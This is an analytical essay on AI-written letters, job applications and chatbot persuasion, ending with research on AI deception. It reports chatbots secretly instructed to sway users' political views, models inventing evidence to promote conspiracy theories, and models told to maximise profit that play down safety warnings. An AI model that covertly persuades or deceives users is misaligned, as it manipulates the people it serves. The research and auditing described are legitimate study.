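Researchers can randomise whether a person or an AI wrote a message, as well as who seems to have sent it. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University did this with GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. They wanted to know whether someone could distort legislators' view of public opinion by sending them large numbers of invented letters.

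### Student letters and GPT-3 letters

Kreps and Kriner chose six issues: gun control, reproductive rights, education, health, policing and taxes. Students wrote letters to legislators, arguing a left-wing or right-wing position on each. According to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), the researchers trained GPT-3 on 12 letters, one for each side of each issue, and generated 100 new letters for each side.

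The researchers invented the senders, combining common first names from Social Security records with common surnames from the census. To keep the emails from looking like spam, they first phoned about 30 offices in seven states and asked how much email arrived each week. A program then sent emails every other day until about 7,100 state legislators had received four or five each, for a total of 32,398.

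Offices answered 17.3 percent of the student letters and 15.4 percent of the GPT-3 letters, a gap of 1.9 percentage points. The GPT-3 letters therefore drew about 11 percent fewer replies. A rough calculation that treats the emails as independent puts the true gap between 1.1 and 2.7 points.

Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that the gap in reply rates differed by issue. Reply rates were almost identical for gun control and health. The GPT-3 letters did slightly better on education, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower. With about 5,400 emails per issue, each gap has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a small gap could have gone undetected on the issues that appeared to have none.

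It is unclear why three issues showed a gap. GPT-3 may have written worse letters on those issues, but the blunders the researchers describe come from right-wing letters on gun control, where there was no gap.

### What a reply reveals

Kreps and Kriner took a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, reasoning that busy staff would not answer something robotic. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) go further in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, citing the experiment as evidence that legislators "largely cannot distinguish" machine-written mail from human mail, but reply rates cannot establish that.

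Suppose offices answer a share r of the letters they believe and a share q of the letters they suspect. If they suspect a share s_A of the AI letters and s_H of the student letters, then

$$\text{gap}=(s_A-s_H)(r-q)$$

If offices never suspected a student letter, the 1.9-point gap in reply rates is the share of AI letters they suspected multiplied by the drop in reply rate when they suspected one. The experiment doesn't measure these two factors separately. Offices could have suspected 11 percent of the AI letters and answered none of those, or suspected nearly half and answered 13.3 percent of those, against 17.3 percent of the rest. If an office sends a form letter to everyone, its replies don't show whether it suspected any of the letters.

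The student letters were fake too. Legislators later told the researchers that they spot fakes by the absence of local details or, in small districts, by a name they don't recognise. They could spot an invented name as easily on a student's letter as on one written by GPT-3. Offices could therefore have suspected many letters of both kinds, and the gap between the two would still have been small. Detecting this would have required a third group of letters, from real constituents.

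Some offices replied despite noticing something odd. One GPT-3 letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who claimed to be a single father. According to Gothamist, the legislator wrote back in support of gun rights, asked whether Rebecca was really the sender's name, and requested a meeting. This reply counts as a success for the AI letter if the measure is the number of replies.

Asking recipients directly is a better test of whether they can recognize AI writing. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 401 recruiters judge cover letters that students had written with or without ChatGPT. The recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters had been written with it. The result may not apply to AI-written messages sent to legislators, because the students had worked on the letters themselves and a legislator who knows the district has clues that a recruiter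 lacks.

A reply is even weaker evidence of influence. One legislator thanked "Margaret", supposedly a 15-year-old girl, for urging support for wider access to reproductive health care, but may already have held that view. An unanswered letter can also have influence, because staff may add it to a tally of opinion.

Votes would be a better measure. Kreps and Kriner randomised the letters' political slant, so in principle one could compare the votes of legislators who received a left-wing letter on an issue with the votes of those who received a right-wing one. With about 2,700 letters on each side, that comparison could reliably detect a shift of about 4 percentage points before adjusting for party. A single email is unlikely to move votes that much, and many legislatures would not have voted on the issue.

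### When offices use AI to read and answer

The gap measured in 2020 is a poor guide to the gap today. Newer models write more consistent letters, which should narrow it, but readers now have far more reason to be suspicious, which could widen it. About half of all emails at one British Labour MP's office now involve AI in some way, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026).

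Recipients have also begun to use AI. Wiltshire Council in England is considering software that would summarise long emails and draft first replies, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026). *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to government. In 21 of them, the government responded by introducing its own AI tools.

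Recipients' use of software to handle their mail changes what a correspondence study measures. If the software drafts an answer to every email and staff send it, the reply rate approaches 100 percent for both AI-written and human-written messages, and the gap between them disappears even if staff view them differently. If staff read only a software summary of each email, authorship can affect them only through that summary.

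Researchers would then need outcomes that still require effort from the office, such as a phone call, a meeting or a case that staff open and pursue. Constituents care about that effort too. Arizona Agenda's *Building a better GPS* describes a mother who learned that ChatGPT had written a thoughtful reply she received from a politician and said, "I'd rather you just not respond at all."

### Helping real jobseekers instead of inventing applicants

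Employment researchers can avoid some of these problems by following real people until they are hired. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2021 with a large online marketplace for freelance work. As 480,948 new jobseekers registered, the platform randomly gave half of them a writing assistant that underlined errors in their profiles, which served as résumés, and suggested corrections. The assistant improved existing text but did not write it.

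The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who had the platform's approval and had written something in their profile. In the following month, 3.3 percent of those with the assistant found work, compared with 3.1 percent of those without it, a relative increase of 8 percent (with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 13 percent).

A correspondence study that measured only interviews might have missed this effect, because the assistant made no difference to their number. Van Inwegen and colleagues could also see pay and employers' private ratings. Workers hired from the assisted group earned an average of $18.62 an hour, compared with $17.17 for those hired from the other group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059) or to differences in who was hired.

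Employers' ratings of the workers they hired offer evidence about why better writing helps. Clean prose may signal a capable worker, in which case software that supplies it should mislead employers into hiring weaker people and leave them less satisfied. It may instead just make a person's real abilities easier to see, and then employers should be as satisfied as before. Average ratings were 8.84 out of 10 in both groups, which the researchers take as support for the second explanation.

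That evidence is weaker than it looks, because only about one in thirteen hires in the assisted group was an extra hire caused by the software. If employers had rated those extra workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07 points, or about one standard error. The researchers report that they could have detected a shortfall of 0.2 standard deviations among the extra hires, but their printed standard errors imply that the shortfall would have had to exceed one standard deviation to be detected.

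This design also gives researchers less control. In a correspondence study, they can send the same résumé with and without spelling mistakes and attribute any difference in employers' responses to the mistakes. Van Inwegen and colleagues randomised only access to writing help, and jobseekers decided how to use it. Those with access might also have applied for more jobs or asked for more money, though the data show no sign of either. As with live testers, researchers cannot randomise a jobseeker's race. They also need a platform's cooperation.

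The 8 percent figure is an intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of assigning people to a treatment, whether or not they receive it. If only some people take up an offer, the effect on them is larger. Researchers estimate this larger effect by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of cases in which the offer led to use, assuming an unused offer has no effect.

### Cover letters from ChatGPT and AI skills on a résumé

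Abbas Nejad and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which could write the whole text. In spring 2024 they gave 137 Dutch university students an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at one of four large companies. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT, which was blocked for the others. Recruiters from the companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by about 0.2 standard deviations, most of all for weaker applicants, but did not make the recruiters more inclined to offer an interview. ChatGPT improved the generic parts, such as the introduction and conclusion, but the recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation. With only 137 students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on interviews. The recruiters were also only rating how likely they would be to invite each applicant, with no vacancy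 to fill.

Other researchers have kept the traditional fictitious applicant and varied whether the résumé lists AI skills. This tests how employers value knowledge of AI, not how they react to AI-written text. Drydakis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Capital and Employment Prospects*, found that British graduates with AI skills received more interview invitations, and for better-paid jobs. According to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, the advantage in invitations at large firms was 35.9 percent and the difference in salary was about 10.5 percent.

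*Do AI skills improve employment chances?*, a 2024 draft by Danilov, Firpo and Niemann, seems to contradict this. In 2021 they sent one résumé to each of 1,185 British employers, for jobs in fields such as marketing, logistics and finance. Employers invited 8.8 percent of the applicants with AI skills to an interview and 7.3 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

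But the two studies may agree. In the draft, applicants with AI skills had a 20 percent higher invitation rate, but the sample could reliably detect only an increase of 4.2 percentage points, or nearly 60 percent, so it would probably have missed an advantage as large as the one Drydakis found at large firms. Both studies also date from before AI was generally used at work, or from the first years of that use, so neither is a good estimate of how much the same line on a résumé helps an applicant now.

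### When everyone sends them

These experiments all either changed only a few people's messages or ended before recipients could adapt. An advantage measured this way can disappear once everyone uses AI to write their messages.

The simplest reason is competition. Suppose 50 equally good people apply for one job, and an AI-written letter makes an applicant 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a rival without one.

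| Applicants with AI letters | Chance with an AI letter | Chance without | People hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1 |
| 25 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 1 |
| 49 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1 |
| 50 | 2.0% | – | 1 |

An experiment would find a clear benefit in each of the first three rows, even though the letters create no jobs. Van Inwegen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many of the extra hires they found came at other jobseekers' expense.

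The letter also loses value as a signal. Suppose a fifth of applicants are strong, and 80 percent of strong applicants but only 20 percent of weak ones tailor their letters to the job. Half of the tailored letters then come from strong applicants, so an employer has reason to read them first. If everyone gets an AI writing tool, and all the strong applicants and 90 percent of the weak ones now send tailored letters, only 22 percent of those letters come from strong applicants, barely more than the 20 percent in the whole pool. A weak applicant who was the only one with the tool would have benefited from employers' belief that tailored letters tend to come from strong applicants, but employers would stop believing this once most applicants used the tool.

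In April 2023 Freelancer.com, another online marketplace, gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that writes a letter tailored to the job. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, analysed 5.8 million applications from before and after the launch. Access to the button raised a worker's chance of hearing from an employer by 0.38 percentage points, or about 5 percent. Because access led to use in only about 12 percent of applications, the estimated effect of using the button is larger, at 3.2 percentage points. However, access was not random, and the researchers consider this result only suggestive.

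The change across the whole market is clearer. After the launch, the link between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer responded weakened by 52 percent. It weakened by 36 percent even for letters written without the button, so workers who tailored their own letters benefited less from doing so. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation on the platform, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work there. Total hiring did not detectably change.

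These are before-and-after comparisons, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month earlier, so the button may not be the only cause. But other AI writing tools would have weakened the signal in the same way.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimated how losing the signal could affect hiring. Before language models, a letter that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker on the same platform as much as cutting the asking price by $26. They built a model of the market from that period and removed the letters. In the model, workers in the top fifth by ability were then hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Removing the letters entirely is an extreme case, since in the actual data employers still gave tailored letters about half their former weight when deciding whom to contact.

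Letters to public bodies can lose their value in a similar way. Kreps and Kriner point out that officials have long treated mail as a sign of how much people care, because writing takes effort. Scully and Henderson (2026) report in *Building the Canals Before the Flood* that in 2026 supporters of a Sydney go-kart track used AI to help send the city council 3,682 submissions about a planning application. The previous record was 800. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan had dismissed consultation responses in batches. An experiment that sends each office five letters can't show how the office would treat five thousand, or whether it would discard genuine letters along with the AI-written ones.

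The same limit applies when AI helps people claim something they may be entitled to. Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026), in *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, offered households a chatbot that helps with property tax appeals. Access raised the share who appealed without a paid agent from 41.4 to 50.5 percent, and the increase was smaller among less-advantaged households. If every household had such a chatbot, the office that hears appeals might take longer to decide each one or adopt stricter rules, and the experiment could not have detected either change.

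To measure these effects, researchers have to randomise how many people use the tool as well as who does. A job platform could offer it to nobody in some occupations, to a quarter or half of applicants in others, and to everyone in the rest. Comparing applicants within an occupation would show the advantage the tool gives an individual applicant. Comparing occupations would show whether employers hire more people, or better ones, when use is widespread. The sample size for the second comparison is the number of occupations, not the number of applicants.

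## What field experiments add to laboratory measures of persuasion

Researchers can count replies and callbacks without the recipient noticing. Persuasion is harder to observe because researchers usually have to ask people what they think. Most evidence on AI persuasion therefore comes from survey experiments, which researchers often call laboratory studies although participants take part online. In these experiments, a few minutes with a chatbot can change political opinions considerably. But in a field experiment published in November 2026, a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely changed them.

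### A paid conversation on a set topic

In the standard design, researchers pay participants and assign each one a political issue. Participants rate their agreement with a statement about the issue, often from 0 to 100, and then exchange messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. A control group has no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

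The largest such study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. It reports 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000, perhaps because the larger figure counts some people more than once. Participants received a fixed fee after two rounds of messages, but they continued for seven on average, over about nine minutes.

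The conversations moved opinions by around 10 points on average. GPT-4o moved them by about 9 points in conversation, compared with 6.1 points when participants instead read a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The study also compared ways of making a model more persuasive. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 with a basic instruction. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size but with different post-training differed in effect by 3.5 points. The researchers predict a gain of only 1.6 points from training a model with ten times as much computing power. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially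 disagreed, but more of the model's claims were false.

Also in 2025, a Nature study by Hause Lin and colleagues applied the same approach to elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points in about six minutes. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes that as roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.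 Scientific American gives the sample sizes there as about 1,500 and 2,100.

Participants in Lin's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a study of 1,500 British adults, found that this knowledge can make a large difference. The chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points when participants saw no notice, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI, which almost everyone had recognised anyway. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, the increase fell to 6.3 points. A chatbot might therefore be more persuasive when people aren't told its aim, as long as it gets the chance to argue.

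### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. In four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

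| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points |
| AI models | – | About 13 points |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their performance moved closer to the AI's but still fell short of it.

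The AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A donation is better evidence than a stated opinion, but participants were giving away money they had just received from the researchers. The canvassers also had to persuade people by typing, which may not be how they usually work.

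Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Laboratory studies leave out how a persuader gets people to listen. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and can then accept or reject it. If r is the share of voters who receive the message and a is the share of those whom it persuades, then

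$$\text{share of all voters persuaded}=r\times a$$

A laboratory study pays people to read the message, so it measures the share of readers who are persuaded but not the share of people the message would reach outside the laboratory. The number of people persuaded depends on both. For example, a chatbot that persuades 13 percent of the people it talks to, but talks to only 1 percent of voters, persuades 0.13 percent of the electorate. An advertisement that persuades 1 percent of its viewers and reaches 80 percent of voters persuades 0.8 percent, about six times as many.

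Chen and colleagues tested how persuasive a chatbot was in two experiments with about 10,400 people in total. In the first, the chatbot and a teacher in a three-minute video each argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for benefits of this kind by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, both effects were still about 0.2 points. The second experiment covered three issues, and the chatbot again did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

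The chatbots in the two experiments were probably not as persuasive as they could have been, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that chatbots outdo advertisements. Chen and colleagues based their instructions on training materials for canvassers, which stress listening and building rapport. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructions modelled on such canvassing worked worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Chen's chatbots also typically wrote only 260 to 280 words in a whole conversation, less than the AI that beat the debaters wrote in a single reply.

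Getting people to listen also costs money. A campaign that spends $8 to get each voter into a conversation, and persuades 13 of every 100, pays about $62 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues estimated from simulations that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with traditional methods. They still thought that chatbots posed no substantial threat yet, because campaigns can expand traditional methods much more easily. A more persuasive chatbot lowers the cost per persuaded voter, but it doesn't make more voters willing to talk to it. Simon also argues that the hard part is getting people's attention.

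### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both steps in the same people. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default and offered Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. These users spent about four weeks getting used to the service, partly through paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

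The topic was universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because many Americans have no firm opinion on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation.

Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot used by 1,422 people a hidden instruction to argue against each user's existing view of UBI in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted. The 1,106 people in the control group used the same service without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, but then had one conversation in the final survey with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. This conversation repeated the standard laboratory test on people from the same sample.

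The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They therefore added an economics story to each user's daily news digest on 9 September and suggestions for conversations about economic topics on 16 September. All three groups got both changes, which kept the comparison fair, but the new features steered users towards economics more than an ordinary chatbot would. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had encountered UBI. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

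In each group, 81 percent of participants answered the final survey, 2,566 people in total. Those who answered were also similar across groups in background and earlier opinions, so attrition is unlikely to explain the results.

The covert chatbot moved opinions in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent interval runs from just below zero to 0.069. The result is statistically significant only in the preregistered one-sided test, and seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. Detecting an effect this small with 80 percent power in a conventional two-sided test would take about 5,600 respondents.

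In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the covert chatbot did. An effect of that size is typical of laboratory results. It would be about 10 points on the scale Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used, where one standard deviation was about 27 points. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. The open conversation changed the vote by 21 percentage points, while the covert chatbot changed it by 1 point, which could easily be chance.

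Some users noticed a difference. The covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 for each), although they trusted it as much and had used it about as often. Users noticed the persuasion far more in the open conversation, rating the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them.

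### Recruited users instead of strangers

The experiment took place in the field but was not an audit study, because participants had volunteered, were paid and had agreed that they might see persuasive information. Only the instruction given to the chatbot was hidden from them.

Because the researchers recruited participants, they could survey them before and after the treatment and examine their conversations. This let the researchers count how many participants had encountered UBI, which would have been impossible in an audit of strangers. Participants had also consented, unlike the Reddit users that researchers covertly argued with through AI accounts in an earlier experiment.

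The main drawback is that the participants and the setting were unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters invited signed up. Of those randomised, 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 73 percent of everyone invited, and Democrats were overrepresented. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, so they probably used the chatbot more than they otherwise would have, giving it more chances to mention UBI. On the other hand, the warning about persuasive information may have made them warier, although it was much vaguer than the notice that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study.

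### How much of the gap exposure explains

The obvious explanation for the small effect is that many people never encountered the argument. The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, and 40 percent of the covert group never saw a mention of UBI. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest is

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60}\approx 0.057$$

This is still only about a sixth of 0.36. If everyone who encountered UBI had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would have been 0.6 × 0.36, or about 0.22. Low exposure therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

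Dividing 0.034 by 0.60 to get 0.057 assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations that mentioned UBI. If it also slanted answers about taxes or automation without naming UBI, some of the effect came from people counted as unexposed, and 0.057 is too high. The division also assumes that the comparison groups never encountered UBI. If some of those users raised it themselves, the right divisor is the difference in exposure between the groups, which would be smaller than 0.60 and give a larger effect. A third assumption is that the instruction kept no one from a UBI conversation they would otherwise have had. Finally, the 60 percent describes everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, while the 0.034 comes only from those who answered the final survey, who may have used the chatbot more.

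Velez and colleagues also did a stricter version of the calculation, counting only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, since it sometimes mentioned UBI without doing so. Among people who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of having such a conversation by 51 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.068 per person reached, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.136, the top of which is less than half of 0.36.

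| What the estimate measures | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Assignment to the covert chatbot | 0.034 |
| Encountering any mention of UBI | 0.057 |
| Hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side | 0.068 |
| The same, for people with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey | 0.14 |
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |

The fourth row suggests that timing explains part of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, but some covert arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey. People with a recent opening may differ from the rest in other ways, so the row does not establish that timing is the cause.

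A test on the same service before the UBI experiment provides better evidence of fading. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A random half got a version secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the rest got a balanced version. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was undetectable after nine. If the effect of the open UBI conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.21 after three weeks, only three to four times the effect per person reached. The researchers had planned to measure how long the UBI effect lasted, but cancelled the follow-up survey because the covert effect was so small.

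The social media test also shows that a hidden instruction can work when users discuss the topic at length. In the UBI experiment, the sentences naming UBI typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who encountered UBI did so in nearly four conversations on average, so they may have read about 200 words on it over the eight weeks. Brief remarks spread over several weeks seem to persuade less than a similar number of words in one conversation, where the chatbot can answer objections. But a few heavy users probably raise that average, and many people must have read much less.

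The direction of the argument may also have mattered. The chatbot often conceded the benefits of UBI before arguing against it, while its arguments in favour were more direct. Dividing by exposure in each direction gives an effect of about 0.09 for opponents of UBI and 0.04 for supporters. The effect of the open conversation was about two and a half times as large for opponents (0.22) and more than ten times as large for supporters (0.42). The researchers had not planned to compare the two directions, and the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a more direct instruction could have had a larger effect.

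More exposure did not visibly increase the effect. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many openings each would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if each conversation had the same effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.04.

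### Which result is the better guide?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their own experiment favoured the persuader. They chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, paid people to keep chatting and added features to create openings for persuasion. They would expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also note that political conversations are uncommon in ordinary use. In Anthropic's September sample of US Claude conversations, about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 6 percent touched on politics or social issues more broadly.

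A company that tried to persuade its users more forcefully could also drive them away. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages from conversations in which the covert chatbot had raised UBI, and generated new replies using the openly persuasive instruction. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored these replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert chatbot's.

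There are also good reasons to think the experiment understates what a determined company could do. It covered one issue for eight weeks, and nearly half of the people who encountered UBI did not do so until the last three. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train its model to persuade, and in the 2025 laboratory study, differences in post-training mattered more than model size. The company could favour certain sources in web searches, or slant answers on many topics at once. Its users might also trust a chatbot they had relied on for years more than one they had used for a month.

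The laboratory figure is also more relevant when people knowingly enter a political conversation. A campaign or charity can invite people to chat with a bot that openly argues its case, and some voters ask chatbots for advice unprompted. People who accept an invitation are in much the same position as laboratory participants, except that nobody pays them to stay. Neither kind of study has measured how many people would accept or how long they would stay.

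The two results are compatible because the laboratory studies estimate how much a full conversation persuades someone who has one, while the field experiment estimates how much one restrained covert instruction to a chatbot changes opinions across a whole group of users. The field experiment is strong evidence that passing remarks do not shift opinions as much as the laboratory conversations did, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company had its chatbot argue at length. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by randomising how forcefully the chatbot argues, covering several issues, and surveying people at fixed intervals after each persuasive conversation.

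Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can look for it without measuring anyone's opinions. In the UBI experiment, the covert chatbot mentioned UBI in 11 percent of the conversations that gave it an opportunity to do so. At that rate, an auditor who held 26 such conversations would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one mention. A single mention wouldn't prove covert persuasion, so the auditor would need to compare the rate with that of an earlier version or a similar chatbot. The auditor would also need accounts set up to express different political views. This chatbot argued for UBI with people who opposed it and against UBI with people who supported it, so its arguments could look balanced if the auditor pooled all the accounts.

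## What field tests could add to laboratory tests of deception

The persuasion experiments measured how much a chatbot changed people's opinions, whether or not what it wrote was true. Deception is harder to establish because a wrong answer may just be a mistake.

### Telling deception from error

A system deceives someone if it causes them to believe something false and either has the correct information itself or was set up to mislead. For example, if a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for returns because its information is out of date, that is an error, even if the customer loses money. The answer is deceptive if the chatbot had the right deadline on file or the shop had told it to discourage returns. Most of the wrong answers that chatbots gave about voting logistics look like errors, since no company had an obvious reason to want voters to miss a deadline. *Mechanistic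 Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that a speaker can also deceive by leaving something out.

A false answer alone rarely shows whether a model lied or was mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to separate the two by questioning a model twice, once under pressure to mislead and once neutrally. For example, a model told to promote a phone might call it waterproof, then say it isn't when asked neutrally. The benchmark counts that contradiction as a lie. If the model wrongly calls the phone waterproof both times, the benchmark counts it as inaccurate but not dishonest.

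This method treats the neutral answer as the model's belief, which is only an approximation. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers sometimes cannot tell what a model believes, if anything, which leaves honesty without a workable definition. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) avoids the problem by borrowing a definition from research on animals. Under this definition, a misrepresentation is deception if it can change the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit, regardless of intent.

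That definition suits field tests, because an outsider can observe whether an answer is false and who gains from it. It also covers cases where nobody asked for deception. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), models instructed to maximise profitability played down safety warnings and withheld recommendations to alert someone, although they were never instructed to ignore safety.

### What laboratory tests measure

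In a laboratory test, researchers build a scenario in which they instruct or pressure a model to mislead, or reward it for misleading, and record whether it does. Some tests also measure whether people believe what the model says.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and then rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false.

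The researchers removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o. Belief rose by 13.6 points when this chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and was about as persuasive. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level, at least immediately.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Promoting a theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0. But accurate statements could also mislead, because the chatbot could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

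The fourth experiment compared four newer models, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each one to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
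| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

Costello and colleagues write that GPT-5.2 "almost entirely refused", though it still promoted the theory in about one in five conversations. It usually argued against the theory, which is why belief fell. Among the three models that complied, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but counting false statements is not enough to measure how much a model misleads.

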